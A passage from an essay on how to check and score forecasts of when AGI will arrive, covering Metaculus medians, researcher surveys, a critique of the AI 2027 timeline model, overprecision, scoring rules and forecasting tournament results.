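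The step is less straightforward for this question than for most, because a panel could still backdate the answer to a system from 2025. A forecaster who thinks this possible should remove only some of the probability her curve gives to past dates, so her median will move less.

Between June and October 2026 the median moved almost ten months earlier. The fact that weak AGI had not yet arrived can only push the median later, so forecasters must have changed their minds, either about AI or about how the panel will rule. GPT-6 Astra came out in those months. The small difference between the October 2025 median in Anthony's question and the one in Metaculus's latest list is therefore the net result of a move eight months later and then almost ten months earlier.

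An older median date has also passed without a resolution, which should happen about half the time with a 50% forecast. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 on the same question, about 25 years earlier than the crowd's forecast in early 2020. A forecaster can keep moving her median date later without changing her beliefs, despite the joke that AGI is always five years away. If she gives AGI a constant 13% chance of arriving each year, her median will be about five years away every year until it arrives, so a date that stayed fixed would need more explanation than one that moved.

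Shane Legg's forecast has not changed. The log-normal curve he published at the end of 2011 for human-level AGI had its median around the end of 2026. Conditioning the curve on AGI not having arrived by the end of October 2026 moves the median to about 2031 and leaves a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. In late 2025, Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028, while the old curve, conditioned on AGI not having arrived by then, gave about 36%. To get from 36% to 50%, he needed evidence about 1.8 times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 as if it doesn't.

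Legg's forecast in an interview that year had a similar median but a much wider range, and it shifts more as time passes without arrival. Conditioned in the same way to late 2025, it has a median of about 2035 or 2036 and gives less than a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. To reach even odds for that date, he would need evidence more than four times as likely if arrival comes by then as if it comes later.

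By keeping the same date, Legg has become more optimistic about the next few years. To give 50% to the three years from 2026 to 2028, he must think the yearly chance of AGI is about 21%, whereas his old curve implied about 14%. He needs a reason for the increase. The progress of language models since 2011 might well be enough, or he could say that minimal AGI is easier than what he had in mind in 2011.

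### Does it fit with the forecaster's other answers?

If a stronger system must meet every requirement for weak AGI, it can't arrive before weak AGI does. A forecast should therefore make weak AGI at least as likely as the stronger system to have arrived by any given date. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts pass this check. In October 2026, its quartiles for the "first general AI system" were March 2028, November 2030 and October 2036, each later than the corresponding quartile for weak AGI.

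On a third question, 357 forecasters gave a median gap of 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. In October 2025 the same calculation put superintelligence almost three years before general AI, so the crowd's forecasts have become more consistent.

The remaining ten months may not be a contradiction, since adding medians tends to give too early a date. The crowd's 50% range for the gap runs from 8 months to almost ten years, and its late side is long enough to easily move the total by ten months. A superintelligent program might also fail the robotics test in the question on general AI.

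Changing the wording of a question is another way to look for contradictions. The largest known case comes from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The survey often gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so that differences between their answers would mostly reflect the wording.

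A group of 1,714 researchers forecast "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 forecasts concerned "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second event should come no later than the first. The medians in four surveys were:

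| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed answers from 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. That could make both dates too late, but it wouldn't explain a gap between them.

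Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before the question about all occupations, people had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such an occupation will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

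The calculation may have widened the gap. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. Half of the participants received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so a median 93 years away must partly come from extending their curves past the last year they were asked about. The gap was much smaller at the early end, where people had given answers, with 10% dates of 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

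The wording can mislead even people who study these forecasts for a living. Sarma and colleagues state that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions were "Think feasibility, not adoption." If researchers can misread the question in a careful review, some of the 774 respondents probably misread it too.

A smaller change in wording also shifted the forecasts. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away when people named years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away when they named probabilities for fixed years. Neither form is obviously better. A forecaster can answer both forms a few weeks apart, and if she gets 2043 from one and 2057 from the other, a range that includes only one of those dates is too narrow to describe her own opinion.

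### Does it respond to the evidence that goes in?

A forecast presented as based on data should change when the data change. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal applied this check to the model behind *AI 2027*. That model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. It extends METR's trend in time horizons, using the stricter version that requires an AI to succeed 80% of the time.

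In one version of the model, which got about 40% of the weight, progress speeds up. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in early 2025. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

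That limit doesn't depend on where the horizon starts. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years. Starting from 15 minutes, that takes about 16 doublings. If today's AI could manage only tasks of 15 *nanoseconds*, it would take about 52. The number of months needed, before any other adjustment, is:

| How much shorter each doubling is | Starting from 15 minutes | Starting from 15 nanoseconds |
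|---|---|---|
| No shorter (steady growth) | 73 | 234 |
| 5% | 51 | 84 |
| 10% (the model's choice) | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

With the model's choice, making today's AI 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by only eight months, while changing the 10% to 5% delays it by 14 months. The result depends less on what AI can do now than on the 10%, which the forecasters chose by judgement. Every simulation of this version used exactly 10%, so the published range doesn't reflect any uncertainty about that figure.

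A Reddit user ran the whole model with the 15-nanosecond start. The most likely date was still in the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the model's other versions used slower curves. A reader who looked only at the most likely date would have missed this shift.

The *AI 2027* forecasters preferred another method, which fitted a curve to AI scores on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench to estimate when AI would match the best human. This gave an 80% range of about a year, from early 2026 to early 2027, but the simulation did not use that result. Each forecaster entered his own dates instead, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He told titotal that the fitted curve had "informed" the dates. That may be true, but nobody could test it by changing the RE-Bench scores and seeing whether the forecast changed.

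A related test is to run a model backwards. When titotal did this with one forecaster's settings, the model implied that AI research was going about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. The same forecaster's written estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress by only 3% to 30%.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* blames the poor backward fit largely on a bug, and admits that the forecasters hadn't tried running the model backwards before publishing it. Fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months. All the repairs together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 in the method that extends the time horizon, using Lifland's settings, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson.

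They kept the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it more weight. An AI much more capable than people would outperform them at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time has to accelerate. They also expect long tasks to depend increasingly on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project has less to learn before it can manage a two-year one.

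The point about shared skills is plausible, but titotal raised a reasonable doubt. There are many tutorials and worked examples for short programming tasks but few for year-long projects, so long tasks may be harder for a system that learns from examples. Even if growth must accelerate eventually, it may not be accelerating now, or by 10% per doubling. METR can't yet measure horizons long enough to settle the question.

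The repairs moved the median by 27 months without any news about AI. A forecaster who publishes a complicated model should expect critics to find mistakes of about this size, and her range should already allow for them.

### Is there room for the model to be wrong?

Psychologists call the habit of giving too-narrow ranges *overprecision*. In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges they were 98% sure contained the true values of various quantities. The true value should have fallen outside about 20 of every 1,000 ranges, but it fell outside 426. Russo and Schoemaker reported in 1992 that the 90% ranges given by managers in industries from advertising to oil missed the true value about half the time, even on questions about their own line of business.

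Forecasts of real events show the same fault. Over about ten years, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) asked the finance chiefs of American companies for 80% ranges on the next year's stock market return. The actual return fell inside those ranges only 36% of the time. These were experienced people forecasting a number they followed closely, and they had decades of past returns to consult, while AGI forecasters have no past arrivals to learn from.

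People also seem to pay little attention to the percentage they are asked for. Teigen and Jørgensen found in 2005 that people asked for a 90% range gave ranges about as wide as people asked for a 50% range. Soll and Klayman (2004) estimated that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If that applied to Legg's 2009 forecast, which had a 90% range of 2018 to 2036, the range should have been 45 years wide instead of 18.

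That correction is too mechanical to use, because most of the experiments tested people on facts that could be looked up, and the size of the error varied a lot with the subject and the form of the question. Measuring the error for AGI would take many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no such record. The experiments are still a reason to be suspicious of narrow ranges in general. They are also a reason to draw the whole curve, as Metaculus asks people to do, since ranges tend to improve when people have to put a probability on every possible outcome instead of naming two end points.

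Statistical methods don't remove the problem, because they assume the chosen model is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted almost equally well. One curve reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a horizon of only a few months. A forecaster who picks either curve and calculates its statistical error will get a precise range that excludes the other. The *AI 2027* forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

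Survey charts can be misread in a similar way. In the chart by Grace and colleagues, the shaded band around the average forecast is thinner for 2023 than for 2022 because more people answered the survey, which made their average opinion easier to measure. Their opinions hadn't moved closer together, so the band doesn't measure how sure anyone should be of the date.

Even modest doubt about a forecaster's model can widen her range a great deal. Suppose the model gives weak AGI a 90% chance of arriving between the start of 2028 and the end of 2032, but she sees a one-in-five chance that it is the wrong kind of model. If it is wrong, she has no idea of the date, so she spreads the chance evenly over the 50 years from 2027 to 2076. The chance that weak AGI arrives within her five-year range is then only 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. Her 95% date moves from the end of 2032 to the middle of 2064,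 when a quarter of the one-in-five chance, or 5%, still remains. Her median hardly moves, so a careful forecaster can have an early median and a very late end to her range.

Scott Alexander's forecast passes this check. He leaves 25% for dates after 2045 or never, and in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* he attributes part of that to "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". He also allows for the possibility that intelligent people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology are right. He doesn't calculate the 25%, and it's hard to see how he could.

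### When is a range too wide to use?

A forecaster could avoid all these criticisms, including overprecision, by giving 90% probability to the period from 2030 to 3356, as Gott's rule does. But her forecast would be useful for planning only to people who just needed to know that arrival before 2030 was unlikely.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland discusses whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. For someone starting a three-year course in 2027, the relevant number is the chance that AI transforms legal work before the end of 2029. People who all say they are deeply uncertain can give very different answers. Gott's rule gives AGI about a 4% chance by then, while spreading the chance evenly over the next thousand years gives 0.3%. The invented forecaster whose quartiles are 2028, 2031 and 2038 gives weak AGI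 33%. Lifland uses the thousand-year case to argue that "extreme uncertainty" cannot guide action until someone attaches numbers to it.

He is right, and his example also shows that a wide range can still be useful. Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% range spans more than two decades, but his 27% chance of arrival by 2028 is enough to make a student reconsider. The student also needs a forecast of the right event. The Metaculus crowd gives weak AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 1 November 2029, but a program could pass Anthony's four tests without being able to draft a reliable contract.

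Sarma and colleagues add that decision-makers have often ignored forecasts because they can't learn from a probability alone how their own choices would change the outcome. A 20% chance of an event is more useful to a government if the forecaster also says what the chance would be under a different investment policy or after an agreement with a rival. They recommend asking for these conditional forecasts. Each one would need its own range, and a forecaster who gave the same range under every policy would be implying that, as far as she could see, the government's choice didn't affect the date.

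## How can a forecast of a one-time event be scored?

Weak AGI can arrive only once, so we can't learn much about a forecaster's skill from whether her range contains the date. Suppose she gives a 90% range of 2027 to 2040, and weak AGI arrives in 2043. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should expect one in ten of her 90% ranges to miss, and this may be one of them. If it arrives in 2033 instead, her range is right, but a careless forecaster could easily have picked a range that wide.

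A single miss is still evidence that a forecaster's ranges are too narrow. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well calibrated or to be as overprecise as the managers whose 90% ranges missed about half the time. An overprecise forecaster misses five times as often as a well-calibrated one, so a miss should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the forecaster is well calibrated from 50% to about 17%. A hit should raise it only to about 64%.

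### What twenty ranges can show

Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% ranges for 20 unrelated questions. If she is well calibrated, each range has a 50% chance of containing the answer, and there is a 96% chance that between 6 and 14 of them will. If only 4 did, that would suggest her ranges are too narrow, while 17 would suggest they are too wide.

Passing this test is weak evidence of good calibration. If her ranges contain the answer only 30% of the time, she has a 58% chance of getting at least 6 hits. With 100 ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would get between 40 and 60 hits about 96% of the time, and the overprecise forecaster would have a 2% chance of reaching 40.

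These figures assume that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about AI benchmarks are not, because one unexpectedly good training method could push all 20 answers above her ranges, and a single mistake would then count as 20 misses.

Counting hits also means little without the probabilities the forecasters had in mind. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if every prediction had been unlikely, and poor if the forecasters had been 90% sure of each.

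### Two scoring rules

A forecaster could also cheat on a test of calibration by giving an absurdly wide range for half the questions and an absurdly narrow one for the rest. About 50% of her ranges would then contain the answer. A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. A good one prevents this kind of cheating by giving her the best average score when she reports what she believes.

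The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if she was certain and right, and more negative the less likely she thought the outcome was. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance that weak AGI will arrive by 2035. If she reports 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61. Reporting 90% would lower her expected score to −0.76, and reporting 50% would lower it to −0.69.

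The *interval score* needs only the two ends of a range, and lower is better:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/a) × (years by which the date falls outside the range)

Here l and u are the start and end of the range, and a is the probability she leaves outside it. For a 50% range a is 0.5, so each year of a miss adds 4 penalty points and each year of width adds 1. Ending her range a year later adds 1 point for certain and avoids 4 if the event comes after that year, so she should do it only if she thinks the chance of that is above one in four. Her best end date is therefore her upper quartile. For a 90% range each year of a miss adds 20 points, so her best end date is the one by which she thinks the event is 95% likely to have happened.

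In an invented example with three forecasters, Clara's 50% range is 2027–2029, Omar's is 2026–2034 and Ruth's is 2030–2050. The table uses the midpoint of each year. The logarithmic score also depends on the probability each forecaster gave to the year of arrival. A range alone doesn't determine that probability, so those figures are invented too.

| | Clara | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of 50% range | 2 years | 8 years | 20 years |
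| **Arrival in 2028** | | | |
| Interval score | 2 | 8 | 20 + 4 × 2 = 28 |
| Probability given to 2028 | 25% | 6.25% | 5% |
| Logarithmic score | −1.39 | −2.77 | −3.00 |
| **Arrival in 2036** | | | |
| Interval score | 2 + 4 × 7 = 30 | 8 + 4 × 2 = 16 | 20 |
| Probability given to 2036 | 1% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Logarithmic score | −4.61 | −3.51 | −3.69 |

If weak AGI arrives in 2028, Clara does best on both scores because her range includes that year and is the narrowest of the three. Omar's range also includes it but is six years wider, so he scores worse than she does. If weak AGI arrives in 2036, Clara does worst. Omar beats Ruth on the interval score even though his range missed and hers didn't, because he missed by only two years and his range was 12 years narrower. Clara has the best interval score for arrival dates up to the end of 2030, a year and a half after her range ends. Omar has the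 best score for dates from then until the middle of 2037, and Ruth has the best score for later dates.

Ruth's forecast for 2028 gets a very poor interval score but a logarithmic score close to Omar's. She gave that year 5%, nearly as much as he did, because the quarter of her probability that came before 2030 had to fit into a few years. The interval score uses only the ends of the range. The logarithmic score uses the whole curve, but it severely penalizes anyone who rules out what then happens. If Clara had given 2036 no chance, her score would have been minus infinity, and no later success could have repaired her average.

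The logarithmic score also shows how much one outcome should change a reader's trust. Clara gave 2028 four times the probability that Omar did. If weak AGI arrives in 2028, a reader who had trusted them equally should think Clara four times as likely as Omar to have had the better picture of AI. This is modest evidence, equal to what two heads in a row provide that a coin is two-headed rather than fair.

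Scoring can begin before weak AGI arrives. Clara gave a 75% chance of arrival by the middle of 2029. If it has not arrived by then, her score so far is ln 0.25 = −1.39. Omar put 56% on later dates, so his score is ln 0.56 = −0.58, and the evidence already favours him over Clara by more than two to one. Given that weak AGI has not arrived by then, Clara's chance for 2036 rises from 1% to 4%. If it arrives that year, her score changes by a further ln 0.04 = −3.22, to the −4.61 in the table.

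### When the judges can't agree

These calculations need a date, which could be hard to settle, as the dispute over what would resolve Anthony's question shows. Suppose a panel has to choose between a demonstration in 2028 that meets a loose reading of the question and one in 2036 that meets a strict reading. Clara's interval score would be 2 with the first date and 30 with the second, even though AI progress would be the same either way. Averaging the two possible scores would give Clara 16, Omar 12 and Ruth 24, which rewards Omar for being tolerably right under both readings.

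Metaculus gives nobody a score when a question resolves as ambiguous, which can distort the forecasts people make beforehand. Suppose a forecaster thinks weak AGI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and expects the panel to declare half of all early arrivals ambiguous but no late ones. She then has a 25% chance of being scored on an early arrival and a 50% chance of being scored on a late one. Her best strategy is to report a one-in-three chance of early arrival, although she believes it is one in two.

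A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring AGI sooner, while alarming ones can provoke regulation. If a government reads Clara's forecast and restricts AI training until 2035, she will score badly even if she was right about what would otherwise have happened. Conditional forecasts for different policies would avoid this.

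### Scoring the same people on nearer questions

Weak AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so researchers score forecasters on related questions that are answered sooner. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took a more direct approach and studied 95 old predictions of when AI would arrive. According to their abstract, which the charitable funder Open Philanthropy reproduces, experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, with both groups most often putting AI 15 to 25 years away.

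That last finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed. Sarma and colleagues still quoted it ten years later as evidence that experts have no special insight. Experts' disagreement is a better reason to doubt them, since at most one of two incompatible dates can be right.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people 172 questions about threats to humanity. They were either experts in a relevant field or *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on questions about politics and world events. Thirty-eight of the questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

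| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |
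| Average logarithmic score | −2.60 | −1.55 |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts would have given this combination about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the same rapid progress in language models led to all four, so the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than a factor of 65. The outcomes surprised both groups, though they surprised the experts less.

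Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups didn't beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such methods. Taking the median forecast of the whole group improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

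The forecasters' underestimation of progress was specific to AI. They expected clean hydrogen to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year. The superforecasters' median was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

### The forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result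 of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The panel's medians imply growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or about one every seven months. That is close to METR's trend since 2019, whereas the recent four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours. The panel seems to have expected progress to slow to its earlier pace, or to have used the older figure without noticing that it was out of date.

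The panel's experts had made a larger error the winter before. Their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. But a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The problems also change over time, but under the question's rules the answer can't fall below 33%, even if later models do worse on later sets.

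Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself over 18 months. He sits on the institute's panel, so several of his own forecasts are on record:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
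| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

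Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. Nobody has checked whether the same ratio holds for longer predictions. If it does, the "Nobel-level" research that Dario Amodei predicted within two years of January 2026 would come between 2028 and 2032.

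He explains his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the slower one. He also misread percentages. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating the first like a rise from 10% to 12%.

His comparison is informative but not a controlled test. The outcome fell within his stated range for three of his five formal forecasts, which would not be surprising for either 50% or 80% ranges. He chose which questions to discuss, and he wrote before the end of 2026, when some of them were due. Like most forecasters, he expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and he was right.

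Other results are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which people forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, but 20 points too low for Cybench, which tests hacking skills. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, Epoch AI first scored a forecast of 60% against a result of 66.3%, then corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

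A forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence found that predictions registered in December 2024 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the opposite of the usual pattern. In an older Metaculus tournament, according to an analysis on Open Philanthropy's website, people underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in computing, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Forecasters have underestimated AI on many benchmark questions, but that doesn't justify adjusting every forecast toward faster progress.

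### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it is a story with dates, which its writers presented as roughly the most likely course of events. Their February 2026 review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. By October Todd was citing a later estimate from the group of 70–90%.

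The scenario came out in April 2025. At 65% of its pace, an event it placed in December 2027, 32 months later, would instead happen after 49 months, in May 2029. At 70–90%, the event would happen between early 2028 and early 2029. These dates assume that the ratio stays constant. But in the scenario, AI speeds up its own development, so a small early delay could grow into a long one.

The grade depends on how capable the writers thought AI was at the start. In a comment, a member of the AI Futures Project explained that the writers had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, because METR's experiment had not yet appeared. (It found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.) By the end of 2025, AI was helping about as much as the writers had thought it was at the beginning of the year.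 Measured from that mistaken starting point, the year shows no progress, even though there was some, so the low grade is arguably too harsh. But a wrong starting point is also a forecasting error, and it makes sense to report it separately instead of excusing it.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, would give *AI 2027* a much lower grade. He compares it with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, where tasks are messier than on a benchmark. By that measure, the length of research task that AI can complete is far below what *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's trend predicted, and at 80% reliability the gap grew between June and October 2026. So people who underestimated benchmark results may have been more accurate about useful work, and we can't score who was right until forecasters say which of these they are predicting.

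### Does skill at short questions carry over?

Sarma and colleagues doubt that any of these records is much help in judging AGI forecasts. They argue that a person can be well calibrated on precise short-term questions, such as whether a model will pass 90% on a named test next year, and badly calibrated on distant, vague ones. AI researchers know the subject but have no training in forecasting, superforecasters have the reverse problem, and there is no evidence on how much weight each kind of expertise deserves.

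The 2022 tournament offers some support for this. The institute compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate ones, so a reader couldn't have decided which long-term view to adopt by picking the people with the best records. Short-term skill may still be useful in the long term, but nobody can test that until the distant questions resolve.

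Automated forecasters' records are also mostly short-term. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, but the Hindustan Times notes that the contest covers only four months. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the firm Good Judgment says that the questions resolved so far on that well-known benchmark for AI forecasters are mostly short-term and rich in data. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, which gives it an interest in criticizing the benchmark, but the criticism is correct. Even short contests can fail to show which entrants are better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished a season 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots. A gap at least that large would appear about 93% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

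Forecasts of AI progress raise the problem of independence again. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see the repeated underestimates as a single error. AI abilities all tend to rise together, so a person who misjudged the speed of progress from 2022 to 2026 would miss dozens of questions at once, but might forecast well later. Others suspect the method, because superforecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust a little, which works badly if progress used to be much slower.

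The second explanation seems more likely to be partly true, because in the spring of 2026, after several years of similar surprises, the panel still expected task lengths to grow at close to the older trend. If so, the objection about transfer is only partly right. Skill may not carry over to distant questions, but a mistaken assumption about the speed of progress will if the forecaster uses it for both near and distant questions. A reader who finds such a mistake should adjust the long-term forecast only for that assumption. The panel experts' median for AGI is 2050, and it would be too crude to shorten that wait in proportion to their error about task lengths, because their definition of AGI also requires low cost and success in almost every office occupation.

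### What a testable forecast states in advance

A forecaster who wants others to be able to grade her should publish five things along with her dates.

1. **The criteria.** The institute's panel forecasts an AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A forecast of a general learner would need to name the tasks, the standard and the resources allowed.

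2. **The judge.** Criteria this broad need someone to apply them. The institute will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it has. The tournament of 2022 instead asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. That question will be easy to resolve, but it is partly a forecast of Bostrom's opinions.

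3. **The whole distribution, including "never".** The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it comes, quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065. Without that condition, the median would be about 2057.

4. **Intermediate signs, with probabilities.** *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a good format for these. In each of five areas, such as mathematics and game design, its author named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Each pair works as a 60% range for how far AI will get, so a well-calibrated forecaster should expect to see the easier task done and the harder one not done in about three areas out of five.

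5. **What would change the forecast.** *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to take a long time should think again if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

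The last two items work best together. Suppose a forecaster gives weak AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2031. She also gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some model will get steadily better at an office job over three months without engineers retraining it. She says she will lower her 50% to 30% if that doesn't happen. To be consistent, she must also raise it to about 63% if it does happen, since 0.6 × 63.3% + 0.4 × 30% = 50%. If she would stay at 50% after seeing the model improve, then either her 30% or her original 50% was wrong, and she can find that out now without waiting until 2028.
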